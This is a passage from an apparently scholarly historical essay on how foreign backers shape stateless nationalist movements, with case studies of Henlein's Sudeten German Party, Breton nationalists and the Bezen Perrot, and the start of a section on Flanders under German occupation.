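$$\Delta = \Delta' + \delta(m_A + m_B).$$

The first term is the distance that already exists. The second rises with the military efforts of the two sides, $m_A$ and $m_B$, at a rate $\delta$. If B expects foreign help, it arms more heavily, and people on both sides come to feel further apart, which makes rebellion even more likely. A foreign backer of either side can therefore create some of the hostility that later looks like an old grievance.

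Sambanis and colleagues illustrate this with Ukraine, where they argue that rivalry between Russia and the West after 2012 sharpened regional divisions that had stayed peaceful since independence. Their statistical evidence is indirect. They find that an established link between ethnic polarisation and civil war holds only for the Cold War, when the great powers often intervened on opposite sides. In their model, they also take the backer's support as given and assume that the rebels do the fighting. The Sudeten Germans expected the German army to do most of the fighting, so the parts of the model relevant to them are the promised reward and the growing distance between the groups.

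### German ministers in Prague

Under Austrian rule, German speakers had held most of the wealth and the better official posts in the Czech lands. In late 1918 they set up four provisional governments in the border regions and tried to join Austria. Czech troops occupied the towns with little resistance. Jenne recounts that when Sudeten leaders asked Germany for military help in 1919, they learned they would have to settle for autonomy. Austria could not help either. The Sudeten German parties then dropped the demand for secession and asked for self-government within Czechoslovakia.

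This is good evidence for the 2004 version of Jenne's theory. Czech rule had not become less threatening, and President Masaryk had recently called the Germans "immigrants and colonists". The Germans moderated their demands because no foreign power would fight for them.

The new state passed its constitution and language law in 1920 without any minority representatives in the assembly. Where Germans made up at least 20 per cent of the population, citizens could use German with officials and send their children to German schools. But Czechs took over many posts that German speakers had held, and the official language was now "Czechoslovak", a supposed common language of Czechs and Slovaks that nobody spoke.

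Over the next few years the German parties divided into "negativists", who rejected the state, and "activists", who were willing to work within it. In *Circumstantial Liberals*, Rovny (2020) traces the activists' change of mind partly to diplomacy, since Austria recognised the border in 1921 and Germany reconciled with the western powers at Locarno in 1925. Common interests also helped, as German farmers wanted the same tariffs as Czech farmers and German industrialists needed Czech customers. In 1926 Franz Spina of the Farmers' Union and Robert Mayr-Harting of the Christian Socials entered the cabinet, and every government from then until 1938 had at least two German ministers.

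Jenne and Rovny interpret this period differently. Jenne argues that Germany's diplomatic recovery gave Prague a reason to treat its Germans well, and so made Prague's promises to them believable. Rovny points out that Germany, under its foreign minister Gustav Stresemann, was urging the Sudeten Germans to cooperate. A stronger Germany therefore made them more moderate, which is a problem for any theory based only on a backer's power. Rovny instead considers whether secession looks feasible, which depends on whether the backer wants the territory as well as whether it could take it.

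The moderation also had limits. The parties that rejected the state increased their share of the national vote from 5.3 per cent in 1920 to 5.8 per cent in 1925, according to Jenne's figures, although Jenne treats the 1925 election as a defeat for the extremists. The Farmers' Union made the large gain, rising from 3.9 to 8.0 per cent.

The German ministers won some concessions. A government order of 1926 had given minority civil servants six months to pass a test in Czech, and a new order in 1928 allowed wider use of German. Ludwig Czech, a German Social Democrat who became minister of social affairs after the 1929 election, extended unemployment relief and distributed special aid strictly by the number of unemployed in each place, which helped the German districts most. In February 1937 the prime minister, Milan Hodža, promised the activists a proportional share of civil service jobs for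 minorities, public contracts for German firms, and more money for German areas and minority culture.

Rovny nonetheless judges that the activists achieved little on language and national status because most Czech leaders would not compromise until very late. The 1937 agreement came nearly two years after the activists had lost most of their voters.

### Henlein's party and the growth of 1935

The Depression hit the German borderlands especially hard because their factories made glass, textiles and other goods for export. Unemployment there reached twice the rate in the Czech interior, according to Campbell in *Henlein's Flying Bicycle Brigades*. In October 1933, nine months after Hitler took power in Germany, the Czechoslovak government banned the Sudeten German Nazi party and the German Nationalists. That month Konrad Henlein, a little-known gymnastics teacher, founded the Sudeten German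 Home Front, which became the Sudeten German Party (SdP) in 1935.

Historians disagree about whether Henlein's movement was a Nazi party under another name. Former Nazis certainly joined, and Czech scholars put their share of the early membership in Moravia at about 41.5 per cent. But Smelser doubts, in *At the Limits of a Mass Movement*, that Henlein took over their organisation. The Sudeten Nazis had claimed 1,024 local branches in 1932, whereas Henlein's movement had 9,500 members but only four branches after its first month. It did not reach 1,000 branches until January 1935.

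Campbell adds that Henlein's inner circle, followers of the Viennese philosopher Othmar Spann, refused to share power with the leaders of the banned parties. Spann's followers despised democracy and expected Germans to rule over Slavs. But they wanted their own Sudeten German domain, and supported autonomy within Czechoslovakia as a step towards it.

Prosecutors at the Nuremberg trial relied on a speech in Vienna in which Henlein said that the Nazis had chosen him as leader in 1933 (transcript reproduced by PHDN, a French history website). When he gave the speech, Henlein was a Nazi governor and had a strong incentive to claim that he had been loyal from the start.

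The party's membership grew in two great bursts, which Smelser reconstructed from its own records.

| Date | Members | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| January 1935 | 107,785 | The party faces a possible ban |
| April 1935 | 204,401 | Election campaign |
| June 1935 | 370,000 | Shortly after the election |
| December 1936 | 460,000 | |
| January 1938 | 541,681 | |
| March 1938 | 759,384 | Germany annexes Austria |
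| April 1938 | 1,047,178 | Henlein announces the Karlsbad demands |
| June 1938 | 1,347,903 | |

Smelser's figures for 1938 are slightly inconsistent. A monthly table gives the January total as 530,699 and dates the final figure to July, but the differences are too small to affect the pattern.

In the election of 19 May 1935, the SdP won about 1.25 million votes, more than any other party in the country. Campbell puts its share of the German vote at 66 per cent, and Zimmermann (2014), in *Die Wahlkampagne der Sudetendeutschen Partei 1935*, at over 63 per cent.

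Smelser attributes this first burst of growth to politics inside Czechoslovakia rather than to enthusiasm for Hitler, although Germany had recovered the Saar in January after a plebiscite and reintroduced conscription in March. Most of the new members joined before the election, while the party was still in danger of a ban. Smelser reasons that if German successes had been attracting people, many more would have joined after the party's election triumph, but fewer than 14,000 did so between July and October.

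Smelser also found that the number of local branches roughly tripled in the first half of 1935, as the party moved into new territory. Henlein had agreed in 1934 not to recruit in the villages, the Farmers' Union's stronghold, because Spina was protecting the movement in the cabinet. Then a conservative Czech politician, Viktor Stoupal, offered Henlein protection and money, hoping to form a right-wing coalition. Henlein no longer needed Spina, and the agreement had collapsed by December. The Farmers' Union's youth organisation went over to Henlein in early March, and the German small traders' party followed by April. Both had supported cooperation with a state that had done little to relieve the slump.

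The party was also good at campaigning. Campbell describes how it used the state's police protection against the state. At Tuschkau on 3 May, it brought in 300 stewards for a minor meeting where the local authorities counted fifteen Social Democrats. The stewards threw the Social Democrats out, and the police took twenty minutes to stop the fight. The party leadership then sent the president's office a telegram complaining that its freedom to demonstrate had suffered. Henlein toured the borderlands for a month, stopping in 67 places and giving about three speeches a day.

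German money also played some part. The Nuremberg prosecutors dated secret subsidies from the German Foreign Office to 1935, but Zimmermann, who studied the party archives, finds the suspicion that Nazi Germany financed the movement only partly true. He gives more weight to the party's promise of a *Volksgemeinschaft*, a national community above class and party.

Smelser's argument from timing is reasonable but not conclusive, because parties usually recruit hardest before an election whatever their supporters' motives. Henlein also compared the 1935 election to the Saar plebiscite, presenting it as a choice between Czechoslovakia and Germany. Sudeten Germans who voted for him may well have admired Hitler, but they had little reason to expect a rescue soon, because Germany had only just begun to rearm openly.

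### Henlein turns to Hitler

The victory gave the party 44 seats in parliament but no power. Its membership rose by only about 180,000 in the two and a half years after the election. Some 38,000 people, especially workers and women, left between the start of 1937 and March 1938. The campaign had raised hopes that the party could not meet. In one town, the stewards came to the local office looking for work the day after the vote. Former Nazis, who had more experience of mass politics than Henlein's advisers, gradually took control of the party.

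Henlein dismissed Hodža's offer of February 1937 as insufficient and asked for self-rule. On 19 November he wrote to Hitler and put his own future and that of the Sudeten Germans in Hitler's hands. Smelser interprets the letter as a desperate attempt to remain leader. The German minister in Prague, Ernst Eisenlohr, said in February 1938 that a minority could neither vote itself into power nor overthrow a much stronger government, so its excited followers could hope only for a German invasion.

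Jenne's theory explains Henlein's answer to Hodža, since he met a concession with a larger demand. It explains his letter to Hitler less well. Henlein turned to Germany because he was losing control of his own party and needed a foreign patron to keep it, not to get a better bargain from Prague.

Rovny looked for a similar shift among the moderate activists by counting words such as "nation", "German" and "minority" in 399 parliamentary speeches by 22 leading German politicians. The activists used these words less after they joined the government in 1926 but more from 1933, and by 1938 they sounded almost like the negativists. Rovny concludes that they changed because Germany's rise had made leaving the state feasible. But most of their voters had gone to Henlein in 1935, so the activists may instead have been copying a successful rival.

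### The growth of 1938

On 12 March 1938 German troops entered Austria, and Germany annexed the country the next day. The SdP had 548,633 members at the end of February and more than a million two months later. By the summer nearly 40 per cent of all Sudeten Germans, including children, belonged to it. In 1935 the Nazi party had enrolled only about 4 per cent of Germany's population.

Smelser attributes this second burst mainly to events abroad because nothing inside Czechoslovakia explains its timing. Unemployment had eased somewhat, and the party had been stagnating for more than two years. In March, however, Germany absorbed Austria without a fight and seemed likely to do the same to Czechoslovakia. The party's growth slowed in early summer, when the expected annexation had not come and the Czechoslovak army had mobilised. That would also fit Smelser's reading, but by then the party was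 running out of people to recruit, which could explain the slowdown too.

Some people joined the SdP for reasons other than hope. *Sudeten Germans* (1938), a report in the New Zealand newspaper Dominion, relayed a Czech paper's accusation that Henlein's followers were threatening people in the frontier districts with a "day of judgment" unless they joined. The Nuremberg prosecutors, in a passage available on PHDN, described growing terror in places the party dominated. Others came in with their old parties. The Farmers' Union merged with the SdP after the annexation of Austria, and only the German Social Democrats stayed out. Those who joined from fear and those who joined from hope both expected Germany to come, so both are evidence of the backer's influence, but only those who joined from hope are evidence that people wanted German rule.

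### The Karlsbad demands and Munich

Germany now took direct control of the party's tactics. On 16 March Eisenlohr cabled Berlin that Henlein and his deputy, Karl Hermann Frank, had promised to base the party's actions solely on German foreign policy and to clear their speeches with Eisenlohr. PHDN reproduces part of the cable, and in the copy held by Harvard Law School, Eisenlohr hopes to have the party "under firm control". The next day Henlein wrote to the German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, to thank him for the annexation of Austria. He asked for an early meeting because, he said, the new situation required a fresh look at Sudeten German policy.

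According to PHDN, Henlein met Hitler on 28 March and went to the German Foreign Office the next day. The minutes of the second meeting, also on PHDN, record that Eisenlohr was to tell Czechoslovak politicians privately that the party's demands were reasonable. Rovny quotes Henlein summing up the plan to Hitler: "We must always demand so much that we can never be satisfied."

Henlein published the demands at Karlsbad on 24 April. They included full self-government for the German areas and the right to profess Germany's political philosophy, which meant Nazism. Henlein also wanted Czechoslovakia to give up its alliances with France and the Soviet Union. The Spectator's *Herr Henlein's Claims* (1938) observed that this last demand could only have come from Berlin. The demand also made a settlement nearly impossible, because without allies Czechoslovakia would have had no protection against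 Germany's next demands.

New Zealand Herald's *German Czechs* (1938) reported that Hodža had begun talks in late March with Ernst Kundt, one of the party's deputies. Ludwig Czech, the last German minister, had just resigned. Each time the government gave way over the following months, Henlein asked for more. In early September President Edvard Beneš offered to meet most of the Karlsbad demands, and the party broke off the talks. Henlein and Frank fled to Germany in mid-September, according to PHDN.

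At Munich at the end of September, Britain, France, Germany and Italy agreed to give Germany the areas where most people spoke German. No Czechoslovak representative took part in the talks. The SdP merged into the Nazi party, and Henlein became a provincial governor with little real power. Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939, and after the war Czechoslovakia expelled most of its Germans.

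Concessions failed completely in 1938, which is consistent with Jenne's strongest claim. But the talks were a poor test of it. The party's leaders had already agreed with Hitler never to be satisfied, so no offer could have succeeded with them, whatever ordinary Sudeten Germans might have accepted. The offers were also not very credible, because a government that makes concessions for fear of invasion may withdraw them once the danger has passed. The agreement of February 1937 was a better test, but it had barely a year to work before Germany annexed Austria.

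### Unemployment and discrimination

The main objection to the backer view is that Hitler only exploited anger that the slump and Czech discrimination had already created. Two-thirds of German voters had chosen Henlein nearly three years before Germany annexed Austria. Smelser supports this objection with the party's own membership count in eleven districts at the end of March 1938. On average, 25.4 per cent of the German population belonged, but the share varied widely between districts.

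| District | Share of Germans in the party | Neighbouring country | Economic condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gablonz | 32.7% | Germany | Glass and textile industries badly hit |
| Karlsbad | 30.6% | Germany | 35–40% unemployed |
| Böhmisch-Leipa | 28.9% | Germany | 45% unemployed |
| Böhmisch-Krumau | 26.7% | Austria | Very poor farmland |
| Marienbad | 22.9% | Germany | 15–20% unemployed |
| Znaim | 15.3% | Austria | Fertile farmland, 5–20% unemployed |

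Smelser considers three possible causes: closeness to Germany, rivalry with local Czechs, and economic distress. The three districts at the top of the table had all of them. Other districts had only some, and there distress fitted the membership figures best. Marienbad bordered Germany but was less poor, and its membership was below average. Böhmisch-Krumau lay on the Austrian border and had few Czechs, but its farmers could barely make a living, and its membership was slightly above average. In Znaim the rivalry with Czechs was fierce, but farming was good and few people joined.

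This ranking is tentative because it covers only eleven districts and the three causes overlap. The unemployment figures come from a German polemic of 1938, which Smelser uses with a warning. About 70 per cent of the members counted had joined before March, so the district differences mostly reflect the party's earlier growth. They are weak evidence for Smelser's further claim that conditions at home still mattered during the rush to join in 1938.

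The membership figures help to separate the two explanations. The annexation of Austria came at the same time for every district, so it cannot explain why Gablonz had twice Znaim's share of members. Membership also more than doubled between February and June, which unemployment cannot explain because it had been high for years. Hardship and discrimination gave Henlein a large following, most of it in the poorer districts, and the prospect of a German takeover then brought in nearly everyone else.

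Even this division is too simple, because Germany's recovery changed how people understood their own hardship. Many Sudeten Germans believed that the Czechs were deliberately using the slump against them. Smelser finds no such plot, but notes that the apparent prosperity across the border strengthened the belief. *'A Leap into Ice-Cold Water'*, a study of Henlein's manoeuvres, disputes both explanations, calling it a myth that his movement could not have arisen without the economic crisis and Hitler. That may be true of the movement's origins, since German nationalism in Bohemia was much older than either, but it is harder to believe of the 800,000 people who joined in the spring of 1938.

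## The view that shared ideology makes allies: Breton nationalists

Brittany had no mass party like Henlein's, and most Bretons wanted nothing to do with separatism. Germany had no claim on the territory and never promised it independence. Even so, the two main leaders of the Breton National Party (PNB) left for Germany in 1939, urged Breton soldiers to desert, and came home behind the German army. There were no German promises to explain their choice, and ill-treatment explains it poorly, because French rule in Brittany was mild compared with the treatment of Ukrainians. The remaining explanation is that these men already held racist and fascist beliefs and chose Germany because they admired it.

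Breton nationalists did have a complaint, because the French Revolution had abolished Brittany's own institutions and state schools did not teach in Breton. But most Bretons accepted becoming French, and only a minority experienced it as a tragedy, as Rubio Caballero (2013) notes in *Nacismo alemán y Emsav bretón*. Hundreds of thousands of people spoke Breton at home, so the state of the language alone cannot explain why so few of them worked for Germany.

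### From Celtic brotherhood to Nordic race

Olier Mordrel, a colonial officer's son born in Paris in 1901, was about 20 when he joined the small group around *Breiz Atao* ("Brittany Forever"), the journal of a regionalist club founded in September 1918. In *Le nationalisme breton face à ses fantômes*, Carney (2023) emphasizes the members' age. They had grown up on heroic war stories but were just too young to fight in the First World War. They wrote constantly about Brittany's war dead, claiming 240,000 when the true figure was a little over 130,000. At first they argued that France owed Brittany for these deaths and should repay it, for example by teaching Breton in schools. Soon they decided that the war had turned Bretons into Frenchmen and that the Breton race needed reviving.

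Carney concludes that nationalism was a kind of private therapy for men who had missed the First World War. That may be true of Mordrel, but many French boys missed that war and very few of them became Breton separatists.

The group looked abroad for allies and models. Welsh and Irish nationalists disappointed them. According to Carney (2021), in *Peuples et Frontières*, Flemish students in Belgium welcomed Mordrel warmly in February 1925, and he came home an advocate of a federal Europe of small nationalities. When Alsatian autonomists issued a manifesto and founded a party in 1927, the Bretons did the same. The Alsatians soon realised that the Bretons had no money or following. The Breton party failed at the polls and broke up, and about a dozen of its members founded the PNB in 1931.

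By then Mordrel had become interested in Germany. In a 1932 party pamphlet, he called for the northern peoples to return to their ethnic traditions, and *Breiz Atao* began to present Celts and Germans as racial kin. In 1933 he drew on Nazism for a new programme, SAGA, which he hoped would replace the PNB. His colleagues dropped it without rejecting it outright. The next year he founded a journal of doctrine, *Stur* ("Rudder"), in which he urged Bretons to recover the barbarian warrior inside them. Célestin Lainé, a chemical engineer who had grown up in Brest, went further in 1934, when he wrote down a pagan "Celtic faith" that used racism to identify the enemy and justify war against him.

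These dates are the best evidence for the ideological explanation. In 1931 Germany was disarmed and in deep depression, with nothing to offer a Breton party. In 1934 German military intelligence, the Abwehr, sent a young Celtic enthusiast, Gerhard von Tevenar, to Paris to make contact with France's minorities. Mordrel already shared the ideology when the two met.

### Tevenar's money and the Catholic objection

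Tevenar did have money, though. Carney finds that his money kept *Breiz Atao* going, let *Stur* appear more regularly, and helped turn a bulletin on France's minorities into *Peuples et Frontières* ("Peoples and Borders"), a journal that attacked the frontiers of 1919. Articles on Flanders, Alsace, Czechoslovakia and other places of interest to Germany rose from 29 per cent of the journal's content in 1936 to almost 40 per cent a year later. Tevenar also found a place in a Black Forest sanatorium for the party's ailing leader, François Debauvais, in exchange for information on French maritime installations.

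In March 1937 Pope Pius XI condemned the Nazi doctrine of race. Raymond Delaporte, a devout Catholic who campaigned for Breton in church schools, then publicly attacked Mordrel's racism. Debauvais distrusted Mordrel and would have preferred to put Delaporte in charge of the party. Delaporte's money was also useful to the party. But Debauvais sided with Mordrel, and Carney thinks this was because Mordrel brought a connection to Tevenar.

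German money complicates the ideological explanation. Mordrel held his beliefs before the money came, but the money helped them prevail in a party where some members found them offensive. Without Tevenar, Debauvais might well have chosen the Catholic.

### The Rennes bomb and the Irish example

Lainé's violence began before he had any known dealings with Germany. In 1932, four centuries after Brittany's union with France, his secret society Gwenn-ha-Du ("White and Black") blew up the monument to the union in Rennes. The same year, someone dynamited a railway line near Angers before the French president's train arrived.

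Breton militants took their model from Ireland. At Easter 1916, while Britain was fighting Germany, Irish republicans rose in Dublin and proclaimed a republic. Germany had sent them a shipload of rifles, which the Royal Navy intercepted. The rising failed within a week, but most of Ireland had its own government six years later. Breton militants concluded that a small nation should strike while its ruler is at war and accept weapons from the ruler's enemy. In 1933 a writer in *Breiz Atao* argued that Brittany's war dead would have done better to follow the example of the Irish Volunteers.

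In *Bezen Perrot*, the historian Daniel Leach (2008) used Lainé's unpublished memoirs and interviews with his former followers to trace the "Irish example" through the movement, from the first clandestine groups to the alliance with Nazi Germany. His account challenged much French writing on the subject. The memoirs, which Leach and Legros (2012) edited as *Biographie-Memoires, by Célestin Lainé (Neven Henaff)*, cover his life from childhood to 1931, so they show how Lainé became a militant before Hitler was in power.

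Later events also fit Leach's account. Lainé modelled his paramilitary group, the Kadervenn ("Battle Furrow"), on the Irish Republican Army (IRA). Broderick writes in *The Breton Movement and the German Occupation 1940-44* that Lainé and others went to Ireland in 1938 to contact the IRA, but failed. The next year a ship from Germany delivered two and a half tons of arms and explosives.

The Irish rebels of 1916 had accepted the Kaiser's rifles without adopting his politics. Their example explains why Lainé would accept German weapons, and could alone have produced an alliance, but it does not explain his creed. He composed prayers in Breton to Germanic gods and devised a calendar that began in 1934, the year he met Tevenar.

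### The failed state at Pontivy

The French government dissolved the PNB in October 1939. Mordrel and Debauvais were already in Germany, where they called themselves a Breton government in exile. Lainé reported to his French regiment because he did not believe that a real war had started. Until May 1940 Germany hoped to placate France, so it kept the Breton exiles quiet. It then let them broadcast appeals for soldiers to desert. A French military court sentenced Mordrel and Debauvais to death on 7 May.

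After France asked for an armistice in June, the exiles hurried home and chose Pontivy, a town in central Brittany, as the place to found a state. Bertrand Frélaut reconstructs the events from police files in *L’opposition des Pontivyens au «conseil national breton», juillet-août 1940*. On 29 June a convoy arrived with Breton prisoners of war whom the Germans had freed at the nationalists' request. Several of them went home. On the afternoon of 3 July, before about fifty people in the castle courtyard, the leaders proclaimed a Breton National Council and called on Bretons to create an autonomous state.

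That evening they marched through the town to Breton bagpipes. A crowd followed them, booing and singing the Marseillaise. Mordrel later remembered a woman in a traditional Breton headdress screaming French patriotism at them. Pontivy was proud of its Breton dances, costumes and stories, and had hosted a gathering of druids in 1932. Its people saw no conflict between this and being French. They were also still angry about a bomb that had damaged the town's monument to the French Revolution in December 1938.

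The Breton bishops condemned the separatists. The Germans stopped one diocesan paper from printing the condemnation, so the paper appeared with a blank front page. But the Germans did not protect the council for long. Townspeople attacked the castle on 29 July, and the nationalists moved out in early August. On 1 August, New Zealand's Wanganui Chronicle still ran the headline *German Recognition of Brittany* (1940).

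### Why Germany preferred Vichy

Some German officials had taken a serious interest in the region. In mid-July Werner Best, soon to head the German war administration in Paris, wrote a report calling Brittany the cornerstone of Germany's guard on the Atlantic, according to *La Résistance bretonne et les Anglais*. But Germany needed Brittany's ports and coast, and the armistice gave it both without a Breton state. Marshal Pétain's government at Vichy also offered a working administration for the whole of France, which no Breton council could provide. The nationalist party had been unable to hold even a castle, and recognising Brittany for its sake would have put that administration at risk.

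The Germans therefore kept the PNB to put pressure on Pétain. Carney rejects the old story that Hitler had tricked the Bretons with promises, because Hitler had made none. When the nationalists became too noisy, the Germans called them to order. In December 1940 they replaced Mordrel as party leader with Raymond Delaporte, whom they thought easier to manage.

Delaporte, who had condemned Nazi racism in 1937, now led a party that got three-quarters of its money from Germany and published an antisemitic newspaper. Yann Fouéré, a civil servant who had campaigned for Breton to be taught in state schools, started a daily paper with German help and used it to lobby Vichy for a self-governing province. He got a consultative committee in 1942. Neither man had gone to Berlin before the war. Their careers suggest that Nazi convictions mattered most for those who approached Germany before France was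 defeated, and that under occupation a Breton activist could collaborate without them.

### The Bezen Perrot

Lainé spent these years training young men in secret and lobbying for a Breton SS. On 11 November 1943 he signed an agreement with Hartmut Pulmer, head in Rennes of the SD, the SS security service. His men became an armed auxiliary of the German police. The Resistance shot Yann-Vari Perrot, a Catholic priest and Breton activist, on 12 December. Three days later the unit took his name and became the Bezen Perrot ("Perrot Unit"), although Lainé had made himself the druid of his own religion.

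Yannick Botrel, a former senator who has written a history of the unit, has identified 66 members and counts ten known torturers among them. In an interview with Raynaudon-Kerzerho (2024), in *L’histoire de la milice nationaliste bretonne du Bezen Perrot*, he said the Germans wanted the recruits because there were only about 130 German police in the whole of Brittany. The recruits guarded prisoners and buildings, and interpreted at interrogations because some country people still spoke no French. From April 1944 they joined in sweeps against the Resistance. They helped to arrest Jews, and Broderick lists several massacres that summer in which the unit supported the SS.

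Lainé thought he was founding a national army. He asked for a Breton uniform, but the Germans refused. In February 1944 they issued twenty German uniforms, which the men had to share. In May Ludwig Mühlhausen, a professor of Celtic who had become an SS officer, reported that recruitment was difficult because Germany could promise the Bretons neither a special political status nor cultural autonomy. The unit retreated with the German army that August and broke up in southern Germany in April 1945. About ten of its members eventually reached Ireland.

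### Leach and the French historians

Leach defends the wider movement in History Ireland's *Irish post-war asylum*, arguing that the main body of the PNB took a neutral line, partly inspired by Ireland's, and saw the war as other people's quarrel. Lainé's men were a breakaway wing that began as a bodyguard after the Resistance had killed several nationalists, and Perrot's murder pushed them into open collaboration. In Leach's view, the French state then used the group's crimes to discredit everyone who wanted Breton autonomy.

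Some of this is true. Delaporte did discourage young men from joining the unit, as Botrel confirms, and the killings were real. But Lainé made his agreement with the SD a month before Perrot died, and he had been drilling recruits since the 1930s, so self-defence was at most an additional reason. The claim of neutrality is even harder to accept. Carney points to the party's German funding and propaganda, and to its own police, which served the German police. Leach maintains that the party's uniformed youth wing never worked for the SD. Even if that is right, the party was not neutral, because its funding was largely German.

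The sharpest disagreement is over what the members believed, and the evidence is poor. Alan Heusaff, one of Lainé's lieutenants, was the son of small farmers and spoke no French when he started school. He became a nationalist after reading about the Irish war of independence in *Breiz Atao*. In 1989 he told a Welsh television crew that his comrades had been ready to "co-operate with the devil himself, if that would get rid of the French". He also argued that only a Breton state could save the Breton language.

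If Heusaff meant this, he joined because of grievance and the Irish example, and German beliefs were incidental. But he was speaking nearly half a century later and had strong reason to leave Nazism out. He also described a much smaller part in the fighting than one would expect of an officer with four groups under him.

Recent French research has not settled how much ideology mattered to members of the Bezen Perrot. Botrel considers Lainé close to the Nazis but says this was not true of every member. Roser (2025), reviewing Botrel's book in *Yannick Botrel, Le Bezen Perrot (1943–1945)*, complains that it follows the members' careers without explaining whether they acted from politics, a taste for heroism or youthful conceit. Guéhenneux (2025), in *Léon Jasson. Un fantôme ordinaire du mouvement breton*, studies a single member, whom France executed in July 1946 and for whom exiles in Dublin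 held a private ceremony two years later. Jasson left letters and poems from prison. These 1946 writings are better evidence than a 1989 interview, though a man awaiting trial on a capital charge also has reasons to choose his words carefully.

### Could a stateless movement be fascist?

The argument over the Bretons is part of a wider one, which also divides historians of Ukraine and Croatia, about whether nationalists who had no state should be called fascists. The historian Oleksandr Zaitsev thinks they should not, and proposes the term "ustashism", after the Croatian Ustaša. He defines it as "revolutionary integral nationalism developing under conditions of perceived foreign oppression", which uses violence to win national liberation and an independent authoritarian state. Integral nationalism, a term from the French royalist movement Action française, puts the nation above every other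 loyalty. Zaitsev's definition groups the Ukrainian OUN with the Ustaša and distinguishes both from the Italian Fascists and German Nazis, who already had a state to take over.

Tomislav Dulić and Goran Miljan reply that by the late 1930s the Ustaša's doctrine was "basically another iteration of fascism" with local features, and that whether a movement has a state makes no basic difference.

Serhiy Kvit criticizes Zaitsev's definition from the opposite side in *Ukrainian Nationalism, Ustashism, and Fascism* (2021). Kvit accepts that stateless movements form a separate type but objects to the term "integral nationalism" because it is associated with Action française, which grew up in a strong imperial state. Kvit also argues that the OUN was authoritarian only as any underground army must be and that it had no plan for a dictatorship. The three Ukrainian governments linked to it, in 1939,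 1941 and 1944, all included people from outside its ranks. Kvit adds that in a memorandum delivered to Berlin on 23 June 1941, the OUN's Bandera wing refused a dependent state of the kind Germany had given the Slovaks and Croats.

The memorandum shows that Bandera's followers wanted more independence than the Croats got, but not what they would have done with it. Their Lviv proclamation a week later and their part in the pogrom there count against Kvit's reading. Their reluctance to fight the Germans also counts against it, because Kvit describes the OUN as fighting both Germany and the Soviet Union.

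Kvit also relies on the political scientist Alexander Motyl, who argues that fascism is a way of reorganising an existing nation state, so a movement without one cannot be fascist. Because Brittany was not independent, this definition wrongly excludes Mordrel, who tried to give his Breton party an adapted Nazi programme in 1933. It also implies that the Ustaša became fascist in April 1941, when it gained a state, even if its members' beliefs had not changed.

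Zaitsev's category fits Lainé fairly well, and Kvit's objection to "integral nationalism" is weaker in Brittany, where the *Breiz Atao* group formed on the fringes of Action française itself. But the category does not explain the alliance, because a movement can be authoritarian and violent, as Zaitsev's definition requires, and still see Germany only as a source of weapons.

### Conviction or imitation

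Mordrel had already copied the Flemings, the Alsatians and a circle of young reformers in Paris, so he might also have copied the Nazis because they seemed to be succeeding. Kvit defends the Ukrainian writer Dmytro Dontsov similarly, noting that Dontsov admired Mussolini but also the Bolsheviks, the Crusaders and England.

Someone who merely imitates a likely winner should adopt its ideas when it starts to win, express them mainly where the winner can see them, and drop them when it loses. By the first test, Mordrel was not merely an imitator, since he was drawn to Germany before Hitler took power. The second test is harder to judge. In February 1941, after losing the party leadership, he wrote a report for the SS research institute, the Ahnenerbe, which Simon reproduces in *Die Bretagne aus der Sicht des Autonomisten Olier Mordrel*. He declared that blood, not language or culture, made Brittany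 what it was. An accompanying summary credited him with having promoted racial studies and National Socialism for years, and proposed a post for him with a secretary and an office. Both a believer and a job-seeker would have written this. Mordrel also asked for his French draft back so that it would not appear in the institute's archives.

He continued to praise the SS in *Stur* during the occupation. But he had been under a French death sentence since May 1940, so he could hardly have changed sides.

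Lainé's paganism is better evidence of conviction. No German required it of him, it brought him only a handful of disciples, and in a Catholic region he had to be careful about it. He also tied his men to the SD nine months after Stalingrad, when a German victory no longer looked certain, although Debauvais still expected one. France had only one powerful enemy willing to arm him, so nobody can now establish whether he would have taken help from a patron whose beliefs he did not share, though his trip to Ireland in 1938 suggests he would have.

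## The view that occupiers make their own allies: Flanders in two wars

Breton nationalists offered themselves to Germany, which preferred to deal with Vichy. In Belgium, at least at first, the Germans sought out the nationalists. Before 1914 very few Flemish nationalists wanted to break up the country. The German army then occupied most of it and favoured the Flemings over French-speaking Belgians, a policy historians call Flamenpolitik. By the end of the war, an organised movement was trying to dismantle Belgium under German protection. If an occupier can create allies like this, what people felt before an invasion may be a poor guide to what they do after it.

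### Kalyvas on control and demand

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (2008) uses the term "ethnic defection" for people serving a force hostile to the organisations that claim to represent their ethnic group. In *Ethnic Defection in Civil War*, he argues that it is more common than scholars have thought, and that the best predictors are how much territory each side controls and how much violence the insurgents have already used. He disputes the assumption in much research on civil war that people support whichever organisation claims to represent their group.

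A force that holds a village day and night can protect people who help it and punish those who refuse, so it can get cooperation even from people who dislike it. People whom the insurgents have hurt may also collaborate for revenge. But Kalyvas argues that defection often begins when an organisation seeks collaborators, and that only an organisation with enough resources can take them on.

In the earlier *A Theory of Irregular War I*, Kalyvas (2006) explains why outward support is poor evidence of loyalty. He divides a country at war into areas the government controls, areas the insurgents control, and contested areas where both can reach the population. One of his examples is the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa, where a farmer might attend a Communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next day. The local Communists reported that 90 per cent of the villagers actively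 supported the revolution, while the village chief reported that more than 95 per cent had voted, nearly all for anti-Communists. A historian who found only one of these reports would badly misjudge the village. Kalyvas therefore assumes that a small minority is strongly committed and that everyone else's behaviour is ambiguous and changeable.

Other researchers have looked for the causes of defection within the war itself. In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, Staniland (2012) develops a theory from Sunni insurgents in Iraq who joined the government side, and examines it in Kashmir and Sri Lanka. He identifies deadly rivalry between insurgent factions as an important cause, since a faction losing to its rivals may turn to the state for protection. *Militias as a Tool for Encouraging Ethnic Defection*, on Iraq and Sudan, proposes that governments often set up militias to attract defectors,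 not just to absorb people who have already changed sides.

Unlike people in all these wars, most Belgians under German occupation could not choose between armed forces, at least until an armed resistance emerged in the second war. German control can explain why Belgian railwaymen ran trains for the German army, but not why some Flemings worked to abolish Belgium while most did not. The part of the theory about demand is more useful here.

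The term "ethnic defection" also fits Flanders awkwardly, because several organisations claimed to speak for the Flemings. The moderate ones were the strongest and were loyal to Belgium. By their standard, a Fleming who worked with Germany to destroy Belgium was a defector, but he would have said that the moderates had betrayed Flanders.

### The Ghent university and the Council of Flanders

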